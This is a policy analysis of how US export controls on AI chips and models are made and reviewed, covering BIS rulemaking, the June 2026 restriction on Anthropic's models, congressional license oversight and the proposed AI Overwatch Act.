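An agency could also subpoena the startup. A subpoena requires less than probable cause, because the startup knows about the demand and can contest it in court before producing anything. But a suspect warned this way might delete the model. An agency that is checking license compliance and does not suspect a crime has little choice but to use a subpoena, because warrants under the Stored Communications Act are for criminal investigations.

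### Judicial review in the European Union

The European Union relies more on court review after the fact. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough to assess whether the developer is complying, the Commission can ask for access to the model itself, including its source code. It must state its legal basis and reasons but needs no warrant. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

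The same court ruled in 2015 that the Commission could inspect a company's offices in a competition case without a judge's prior approval, because the company could get a full review afterward. Later review works reasonably well for documents, which a court can order officials to return or disregard. It offers less protection for model weights, because a court cannot undo a leak.

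## Public review of chip export rules

Unlike a developer fined under the EU's AI Act, an American exporter refused a license by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually cannot challenge the decision in court, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). That 1946 law is the public's main way to question what federal agencies do. It lets people comment on draft rules, requires agencies to publish their reasons and allows courts to review their decisions.

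### What comments, reasons and courts can correct

In notice and comment, an agency publishes a draft rule and answers public comments before the rule takes effect. This process is best at catching design mistakes. Suppose BIS drafted a performance limit for exported chips that accidentally covered gaming chips. Chip companies would point this out within days, and BIS could correct the limit before any shipments stopped. But an agency can answer every objection and still adopt the rule, and the companies with the most money at stake tend to write the longest comments.

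Published reasons help the public check individual licensing decisions. If BIS approved a sale to one Malaysian data center and refused the same sale to its neighbor, anyone who read both explanations would notice the inconsistency. Readers could complain but could not reverse either decision.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court can cancel an agency's decision if the agency exceeded its authority under the statute, did not follow the required procedure or gave reasons that the evidence does not support. But cases can take years, by which time the chips in dispute may be obsolete.

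### What ECRA exempts

One sentence in Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything BIS does under ECRA from the APA's requirements on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. The main exception is that a company BIS wants to fine is entitled to a hearing. ECRA also requires the president to notify one committee in each house of Congress before changing the export regulations, but the section gives the public no right to advance notice.

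Congress first wrote the exemption in 1949. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, reviewed it in 1991 and found that Congress had originally regarded export controls as a temporary extension of wartime measures and as closely tied to foreign policy and national security. The controls are no longer temporary, and ECRA has no expiry date. In the older statute, Congress at least urged the Commerce Department to publish draft rules for comment "to the extent practicable," but the corresponding section of ECRA has no such line. The older statute was also the only major export control statute that blocked ordinary judicial review, according to a study from the National Academies Press.

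If BIS refuses an application, the applicant can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, so the agency's own head reviews its decision. Under the BIS appeal rules, nobody can appeal against a regulation, but anyone may write to BIS at any time to ask it to change one.

A company can still argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, and BIS has procedures for protecting secret information in such cases. But the company generally can't argue that BIS misread the facts or gave poor reasons, which is what most refused applicants would want to argue. ACUS found in 1991 that Commerce often gave minimal, uninformative explanations for its denials, and Commerce has little incentive to improve them if it won't have to defend them in court.

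### How BIS made its rules, 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the chip controls of October 2022 as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterward. The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then made versions of its A100 and H100 chips for China that exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service. When BIS revised the rule a year later, it answered the comments and clarified several points, but its most important change responded to Nvidia's redesign. BIS stopped relying on connection speed and began measuring a chip's total processing performance and performance density. Comments on a draft might have exposed the gap before the rule took effect, although Nvidia would have had no reason to point it out.

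BIS did publish a draft first in January 2024, when it proposed making compute providers report certain foreign customers, and it took comments for three months. The proposal relied on presidential emergency powers, so ECRA's exemption did not cover it. BIS had not issued a final version when President Trump took office a year later and revoked one of the orders behind the proposal, so we cannot tell what the comments would have changed.

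The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, sorted countries into three groups and capped the compute that most of them could buy. BIS again asked for comments only after issuing the rule. They were due on May 15, 2025, the day companies had to begin complying. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, advised chip, data center and AI companies to start planning for the rule. The new administration did not consult the public before announcing in a May 13 press release that it was withdrawing the rule. It promised a replacement, whose form and timing were unclear according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

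Companies spent four months preparing for a rule that BIS never enforced, and people who sent comments no longer had a rule to influence. The control on model weights remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

BIS released the H200 rule as a final rule on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. President Trump had announced the policy on social media in December, which gave Chinese buyers weeks of notice, but American critics had no formal chance to comment. Critics raised many of their objections at a House hearing the day after the release, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* reports.

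The table also includes a letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic in June 2026, which had the effect of a rule although it was not one.

| Action | Public comment beforehand | What comments changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | No, only afterward | Some clarifications a year later | Still in force, with many amendments |
| Cloud reporting proposal, January 2024 | Yes | Unknown, since no final rule followed under Biden | Did not take effect under Biden |
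| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | No, only afterward | Nothing | Four months until its announced withdrawal, without enforcement |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | No | Nothing | In force since January 15, 2026 |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | No | Nothing | 18 days |

This small sample does not prove that comments produce better or more durable rules. The one proposal that went through a comment period beforehand had no effect while Biden was in office. But the Diffusion Rule shows that skipping the comment period does not make a rule last. A new president can drop a rule more easily when no public record of evidence and responses to objections supports it.

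### The H200 certifications and the tariff

An exporter selling H200s to China must certify much more than the conditions BIS stressed in public. According to Mondaq (2026), the exporter must report the chip's processing performance, memory, connection speed and peak power, which an independent American laboratory then confirms. Exports to China are limited to half of American shipments, measured in total processing performance, and only chips for use in the United States count toward the American total. If Nvidia sold 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could export fewer than 300,000 to China.

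Other certifications concern the buyer. The exporter must submit the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, describe the physical security of the site and name any remote users located in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer sells AI services, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will disclose any transfer of model weights.

Nvidia can document its own shipments and laboratory results, but it would find it much harder to certify that an export will not divert global fab capacity from similar or better chips for Americans, because that depends on other companies' orders at TSMC. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told the House hearing that the ban on military use would be extremely difficult to enforce. If BIS had held a comment period, it would have heard these doubts while it could still change the wording.

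On January 14 President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The tariff is linked to the rule, although neither document makes the link obvious. It applies to chips within two narrow bands of processing performance and memory speed, which cover Nvidia's H200 and a similar chip from AMD, its main American rival. Chips for American data centers, startups, research and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff applies mainly to chips that will be re-exported.

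Because of the laboratory test, a chip bound from Taiwan to China must pass through American customs, where the importer pays the tariff. On a chip worth $30,000, the government would collect $7,500. The tariff carries out Trump's December statement that the United States would receive 25 percent of the sales.

The use of an import tariff matters because a direct charge on exports might be illegal. In August 2025 the administration approved sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and that ECRA bars BIS from charging fees for licenses. An import tariff is easier to defend, but a court might still ask whether one that falls mostly on chips in transit to foreign buyers is a tax on exports. No public procedure required the administration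 to answer that question before it began collecting the tariff.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

BIS can also impose controls without publishing a rule, by telling a single company in a private letter that a particular export now needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has regularly sent these "is-informed" letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific Chinese customers. Public restrictions often follow. On June 12, 2026, Commerce used the same kind of letter to restrict AI models.

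Anthropic had released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. On June 11 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor, told the White House that users could get around the model's safety controls. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, and allowed roughly 90 minutes for compliance, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

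It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was concerned that the unrestricted model could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. A senior official told Lawrence (2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Outsiders could not judge between these accounts because Commerce published neither the letter nor its evidence.

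Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later, which allowed lawyers to examine its legal basis. Commerce had cited a regulation about military intelligence services in a few countries but applied the restriction to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user receives only answers, not the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. But export law generally does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct the source code from it.

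The other authority Commerce cited was a section of ECRA on emerging technologies. According to the text on govinfo, it allows "interim controls" on technologies identified through a process that must include a notice and comment period. Read literally, the section required Commerce to identify the technology with public input before restricting it. Four House members from both parties asked about this in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had tested competing models by the same standard and what would persuade it to lift the restriction.

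ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity executives argued the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later, the Commerce Department allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. On June 30, it withdrew the controls on both models, so the customer's lawsuit had little left for a court to block.

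Officials may have been right about the danger. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds a factual basis in the public record for concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds. A comment period would have been too slow for a threat that officials wanted to stop within a day. But writing reasons for publication would have taken Commerce little longer than writing the letter, and would have shown whether it had a standard or only objected to one company.

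### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models, in which a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the resulting framework was still unpublished in September. In Lawfare in October, Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, an argument Conner had made at greater length for the Center for American Progress.

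Conner's argument relies on the order of events. The Commerce Department first showed that it could take a model off the market in an afternoon. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will find it hard to refuse a request, so Conner concludes that the program is not really voluntary. Because the criteria are secret, the administration could also favor its allies. Conner imagines it naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats.

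The Foundation for American Innovation, which sits elsewhere on the political spectrum, reached the same view of the executive order in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration can answer that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI also described its limited release as a short-term step, and the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks.

Conner's description seems right for June and early July. OpenAI held back a product until officials agreed to its release, which is how a license works in practice. It is harder to say whether the description still fits, because the document that would settle the question is unpublished. In the fall, the leading developers promised internal controls and outside audits in a joint commitment with the White House. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the commitment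 but finds nothing in it about when or on what grounds the government may intervene.

### Does national security justify the exemption?

Defenders of ECRA's exemption argue that advance notice helps the people a rule is meant to stop, that open debate would reveal secrets, that threats develop faster than agencies can consult, and that foreign policy belongs to the president, not judges. If all of this is true of export rules in general, a blanket exemption makes sense.

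The risk that buyers will stockpile chips justifies secrecy before a sudden ban, but only some BIS rules are sudden bans. The Congressional Research Service shares the concern about stockpiling when restrictions are new. The H200 rule, however, relaxed a restriction, so buyers had nothing to gain by rushing. The Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days before they had to comply, and BIS could have spent part of that time considering comments on a draft.

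The need for secrecy also varies with the decision. A refusal may depend on an informant's report about one buyer, but a general rule consists mostly of technical limits that BIS has to publish so that companies can obey them. The letter to Anthropic was secret until Bloomberg printed it, but the secrecy protected very little intelligence because the letter didn't explain how a foreign military intelligence service would use the models.

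Speed is the strongest consideration, as the June case illustrates. Rulemaking that includes consultation can also drag on. In late 2018, Commerce asked for comments on which emerging technologies to control, and in 2020 it asked about a related group of older technologies. A congressional commission later found that Commerce had taken no further action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. Consultation explains very little of that delay, which lasted years, because the first comment period was originally 30 days long, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments*. The APA also lets any agency skip the comment period when it has good cause, such as an emergency.

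The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended repealing the blanket exemption of export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, since the Commerce Department could still use the Act's narrower exceptions when it needed them, including the one for military and foreign affairs functions. ACUS expected that judges would give the department great latitude on security questions but could usefully check whether it had followed the statute and got its facts right.

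Repealing ECRA's exemption might achieve less today than ACUS hoped. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that controls on moving goods and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. If courts accepted this, BIS could skip notice and comment on every chip rule even without the exemption. Lawyers in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expect judges to decide for themselves how far the foreign affairs exception extends, so BIS would at least have to defend its claim in court.

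There is therefore a good case for exempting emergency restrictions and evidence about particular buyers, but a weak one for exempting rules that loosen controls, rules with long grace periods and the criteria officials apply in ordinary cases.

### Temporary rules, published standards and secret evidence

As a compromise, BIS already issues some rules first and takes comments afterward. This deals with stockpiling and emergencies, but an agency has less reason to listen once it has committed itself. It would help if a temporary rule expired after, say, nine months unless BIS had answered the comments and confirmed the rule. However, a sound control might then lapse because a small office fell behind.

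A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the government 30 days to review a powerful new AI model, with one possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer release the model if officials missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Approving chip exports by default would be riskier, because H200s shipped to China are hard to recover, while a developer can switch off a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did.

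Representative Michael McCaul offered a broader reform in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (McCaul, 2026) would give BIS 90 days to publish the standards and factors that its officers should consider under a presumption of denial. Applicants would learn what it takes to overcome the presumption, and outsiders could compare decisions with the standards. Some applicants would use the standards to make a bad sale look acceptable, but BIS could publish the questions it asks without revealing how it checks applications. The requirement would not apply to case-by-case review, which now covers the H200.

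McCaul's amendment also covers is-informed letters. A letter would lapse 60 days after BIS issued a license under it, unless the government published the letter or a regulation covering the same ground. Because the 60 days start only when BIS issues a license, BIS could keep a letter in force and unpublished indefinitely by approving no licenses. The provision also would not have helped Anthropic, because Commerce withdrew its controls after 18 days. Starting the 60 days when BIS sends the letter would close the first gap, and requiring publication within a week or two would have helped with the second.

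The same amendment would set up committees of industry, security and academic experts to advise on the technical limits in export rules. Members would have to sign nondisclosure agreements. Such committees might well have spotted the weakness in the 2022 limit on connection speed, but their work would not amount to public review.

Delayed disclosure works when secrecy is needed only temporarily. BIS could publish its reasons for a decision a year later, with the intelligence removed. By then, the buyer would already know the outcome and the prices would be out of date. For AI testing, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing the compute or capability threshold that triggers review. Developers would then know whether they were covered. Some would probably aim just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with its slower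 chips for China, so officials would have to keep updating it.

Some evidence has to stay secret permanently. ACUS proposed sending all export cases to one federal appeals court, so that the court would build up experience, and letting an applicant's lawyers see classified material under a court order where possible. It also wanted companies to get a prompt hearing after Commerce suspended their licenses without warning. That model would have suited Anthropic's case. If evidence had to be hidden even from the lawyers, ACUS wanted the Secretary of Commerce or a delegate to certify personally that it supported the refusal. This safeguard is weak because the person certifying would be defending the department's own decision.

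The Commerce Department's inspector general is better placed than an applicant to check for favoritism, because an applicant sees only its own file. An inspector with a security clearance could compare hundreds of files and find out whether officials had tested other companies' models for the weakness they found in Fable 5. The findings would still have to reach someone who can cancel a decision, such as a judge hearing the company's case.

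## Congressional oversight of chip export licenses

Courts rarely examine whether BIS was right to grant a chip license, but Congress can. One senior member of the minority party can demand the license file. Publishing its contents takes a vote of a full committee, and blocking the license takes a vote of both houses, which the president can veto.

| Power | Who can use it | Legal basis | Main limit |
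|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | The chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of a relevant committee | ECRA | BIS may answer late |
| Publish information | The full committee | ECRA | The committee must find that secrecy harms the national interest |
| Block a license | Both houses | Ordinary legislation now; a set procedure if the AI Overwatch Act becomes law | The president can veto the measure |

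### Who may see a license file

A chip export license application to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the buyer, quantity and price, information that would be useful to the seller's competitors. The Export Control Reform Act bars public release of this information unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. But BIS gives it to Congress when the chair or ranking member of a committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction asks, according to the bureau's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). The ranking member's right to ask matters most when one party holds both the White House and Congress, because a chair may not want to embarrass a president of the same party.

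Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* describes an exception that lets members read licensing files but keeps the information confidential unless the full committee determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest."

Since August 2025, BIS has also had to send Congress a yearly report without waiting for a request. The report must list each applicant and recipient, with a description of the item, the value of the sale and whether BIS approved it. But it covers only recipients that are both in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, and on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It therefore leaves out buyers that appear only on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

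### From a private request to a public release

On December 22, 2025, two weeks after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the ranking Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, used ECRA to request licensing records. They asked for applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind each decision by January 12 (Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). They also asked for a briefing before BIS approved any H200 license.

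Nvidia disclosed the first approval on February 25. Meeks and Warren later said they had "finally received information" about it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. The information came at least six weeks after their deadline, too late for them to question the decision before it was made. They could say that it worried them, but the Export Control Reform Act barred them from publishing the file.

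Publication of the license data depended on the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee had released such data before, under President Biden. In 2021 it published license totals for Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In 2023 it reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved more than $23 billion of licenses for Chinese companies on the Entity List and denied only 8 percent. Both parties supported those releases.

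On November 19, 2026, a week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish AI chip license information again. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Mast, a Republican, was exposing a Republican administration's decisions, and Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, supported the release. Partisanship therefore doesn't explain the release well, although the Nvidia scandal probably explains its timing.

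### The license data

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send about 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868 of them, or 26 percent. The committee highlighted four buyers, all now on the Pentagon's list.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
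| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 607,868 | 69.1% |

Approval rates varied widely by company. Alibaba got 8 percent of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Excluding Alibaba's request, BIS approved about a third of the chips requested. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* breaks some approvals down by supplier, and several are for 75,000 chips: from Nvidia to Alibaba and to Tencent, and from AMD to a Tencent subsidiary and to the ride-hailing company DiDi. BIS may have capped what each supplier could sell to each buyer. If so, the approvals reflect a general policy more than a judgment about each company.

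An approval allows a sale but doesn't mean that the chips shipped. A Commerce official told the House committee on February 24 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, and the records still listed the orders as "approved, not shipped" on May 11. Nvidia later sold H200s in China, earning $2.4 billion in the three months to October and less the quarter before. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s, about 9 percent of the approved total for both companies. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments.

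Critics and defenders drew opposite conclusions from the same figures. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), former National Security Council official Chris McGuire found it "astonishing" that Chinese military companies received over 30 percent of the approvals. The four buyers' share was 31 percent, but only Tencent, with 17 percent, was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the licenses. The Pentagon had added the other three in February but withdrew that list, and did not add them again until June. After February, though, Commerce almost certainly knew of the Pentagon's suspicions.

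BIS approved about one in four of the chips requested, which Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took as a sign that it was not approving everything "willy nilly." That is weak evidence of careful review, because a company that expects a cut can ask for more than it needs. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low," the committee said, so the ratings could not help reviewers tell one buyer from another.

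Mast's most serious charge concerned Maginfra and New Matrix, which Nvidia's applications named as possible recipients. He called both companies fake, and The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and links to companies under sanctions. Accounts differ on whether Mast said BIS had approved the sale. Inquisitr quotes him as saying "if BIS approved the sale," but Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* says he alleged that it did. According to the news site Forkast, Reuters had reported in July that Maginfra had been cleared to receive H200s.

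Nvidia replied that its shipments were legal, that the review took more than half a year, and that BIS attached strict conditions and approved limited volumes. AMD said it complied with export law. BIS said that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, and that several agencies consult on each decision. Neither these replies nor the published figures show why a particular buyer got its chips.

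### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 to let Congress step in before a license takes effect. On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Lawmakers have since revised it, and the fullest public version is Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the defense bill on June 27.

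The June text creates two tiers of data center chips. "Covered" chips start at a total processing performance of 4,800, or lower if they have high performance density or fast memory and connections. BIS could license them for China under the new procedure. "Restricted" chips start at 21,000, and BIS would have to refuse every application to sell them there. Nvidia's H200, at about 16,000, is covered, while its newer Blackwell chips are restricted.

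Any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 is also restricted if it scores 4,800 or more. A new chip scoring 5,000 could therefore not be exported to China, even though an H200, which is three times as fast, could be. This would stop Nvidia from designing new chips to fit just under the limit, as the company did after the 2022 controls.

The text covers buyers in China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and lets the Secretary of State add other countries under an arms embargo. It also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries, such as Alibaba's subsidiaries in Singapore. Congress would get no notice of licenses for other foreign buyers, so the text would not affect sales like the estimated $1 billion of chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that Meeks and Warren had complained about.

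The bill would end existing licenses for covered chips when it became law, including any of the 879,868 approvals still in use. BIS would then refuse new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would largely control how long the refusals lasted.

At least 30 days before approving a license, BIS would send the application and proposed license to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, along with its analysis, any dissenting assessment from the Director of National Intelligence, and several certifications. For example, BIS would certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support a listed country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. Officials would struggle to certify that honestly for any large Chinese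 technology company. This requirement might stop more sales than votes in Congress would, unless officials came to treat it as a formality.

BIS could not issue the license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within 30 days. The wait would be 60 days for notices sent between July 10 and September 7, so that BIS could not use the summer recess to avoid congressional review. The resolution could state the type and number of chips and the buyer, but no other licensing information.

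"Trusted" American companies would be exempt from licensing when they send covered chips to their own data centers in most countries. They would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, meet security and know-your-customer standards, and limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent. BIS would have to seek public input on these standards, which ECRA does not require for other BIS rules.

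Reports of later drafts differ on how long the ban on the fastest chips would last. Lau and colleagues call it permanent, while Eastland gives at least 18 months. In the June text, the ban has no end date, but BIS could change the technical limits two years after submitting the strategy if it consulted the two committees and a majority of the interagency Operating Committee agreed. The two reports may both be right if the newer version keeps this arrangement but shortens the wait to 18 months. Both reports also say that the newer version restricts remote access to advanced chips.

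### The arms-sale model and the president's veto

Mast compares his bill to the review of foreign arms sales, which Congress has conducted under the current law since 1976. The president must notify Congress of large sales and then wait, usually 30 days, or 15 for sales to NATO members and a few other close partners. At first, Congress could stop a sale by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign.

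The Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made concurrent resolutions unusable for blocking arms sales. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States. The House canceled their decision under a law that allowed either house of Congress to do so on its own. The Court held that a measure changing a person's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but doesn't go to the president. In 1986 Congress switched to joint resolutions, which do go to the president, and the AI Overwatch Act uses them too.

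This greatly weakens Congress's power to block a license. A president who wants a sale will veto the resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Nvidia or the White House could therefore protect a license by keeping the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January 2027, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

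Congress would also have little time. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. A president who used all of them would take up 11 or 12 days of a 30-day window, leaving Congress fewer than 20 to pass the resolution and override the veto. Congress could still pass an ordinary law after the window closed, but by then the chips might have left the country.

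By contrast, once the ban on restricted chips is law, a president who wants to sell Blackwells to China has to follow the ban's procedure for revising the limits or persuade Congress to amend it. Opponents don't need a two-thirds majority to block an amendment. Congress would have real control over sales of those chips, but for the H200 it would mostly have a right to be notified.

### How arms-sale review has worked

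Congress has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution. It came closest in 1986, when both houses rejected a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia and President Reagan vetoed the resolution. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, 66 to 34. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and none of the override votes came close.

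The threat of a vote has still changed some sales. In 1986, after both houses had rejected the Saudi package, Reagan dropped the portable Stinger missiles from it before the Senate voted on overriding his veto. In 1981, he gave senators written assurances about how Saudi Arabia would use American surveillance planes, and the Senate then let that sale proceed by 52 votes to 48.

Committee leaders have more influence before the formal notice. By custom, the State Department shows them a proposed sale informally and usually waits if one of them objects. Such a hold can last for months without a vote. But it depends on the executive's willingness to wait, and in 2019 the Trump administration bypassed one by declaring an emergency, which the arms-sale law allows.

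The June text of the AI Overwatch Act has no emergency exception, so a president could not lawfully skip the 30-day window. In that respect it is stricter than the arms-sale law it is modeled on. But it lacks that law's fast procedure, which lets a senator force the full Senate to vote on taking up a resolution. A majority leader who wanted to protect a chip sale could therefore leave the resolution off the schedule until the window closed, and no senator would have to take a public position.

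Even so, the bill would improve on what happened in 2026, when Meeks and Warren learned of the first license after BIS had granted it. Under the bill, they would see the buyer's name, the quantity and the analysis a month before BIS granted a license, when hard questions might still lead it to change the conditions.

### The defense bill on December 5, 2026

The AI Overwatch Act is not yet law, but its supporters have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The House passed its version of that bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, an attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed over objections to military action in Iran and to the bill's cost.

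Negotiators have since worked on a final version. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to agree to the chip measures, and he did so on December 3, shortly before Huang testified to his committee. Eastland reports that the package includes the AI Overwatch Act with few changes, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking chips and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. Both houses still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it.

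Attaching the measure to the defense bill helps its supporters deal with the veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants the military spending. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century. This approach works once a year for a general rule, but not for a single license, because a resolution against one H200 sale would reach the president on its own. It also makes the process less open, since most members will vote yes or no on an enormous package without a separate vote on who should control chip sales.

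### Delay, politics, lobbying and leaks

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill in January. He shared a post claiming that it "handicaps" Trump's ability to position the United States against China, and commented "Correct," according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The objection has some merit, because a president may want to offer Beijing chips in return for concessions, and the offer is worth less if Congress can interfere. But the president controls chip exports because Congress delegated that power in ECRA, and Congress may attach conditions to what it delegates. The post also blamed the bill on "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic officials. That is not an argument against the bill, and 15 Republicans had joined Mast as cosponsors.

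Representative Darrell Issa, who voted present, had a more practical worry, that congressional review would hold up chip production. "Congress is not a good regulator," he told the committee. He suggested moving the review to the start of the application process. That would save time, but the committees would have to judge a sale before BIS had checked the buyer or written the license conditions.

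The 30-day waiting period is short compared with existing delays. In a 2026 industry survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, 58 percent of respondents reported average license reviews of more than 180 days, and 31 percent reported more than 300, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks. The paperwork could add more delay than the waiting period, because BIS would have to write several analyses for each license after losing many staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20 percent and a drop of about 25 percent in licenses processed.

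Some members of Congress would surely politicize licenses. A resolution would name one foreign buyer, which makes an easy target in an election year, and a member might favor a chip company with a factory in the district. The existing process is also political. Trump allowed H200 sales after intense lobbying by Huang, with a payment to the government attached. Congress would add more political pressure, but at least it would come from both parties. The greater danger is that members would attack only approvals, since nobody would notify Congress when BIS wrongly refused a license. The bill therefore gives officials a reason to refuse licenses in doubtful cases.

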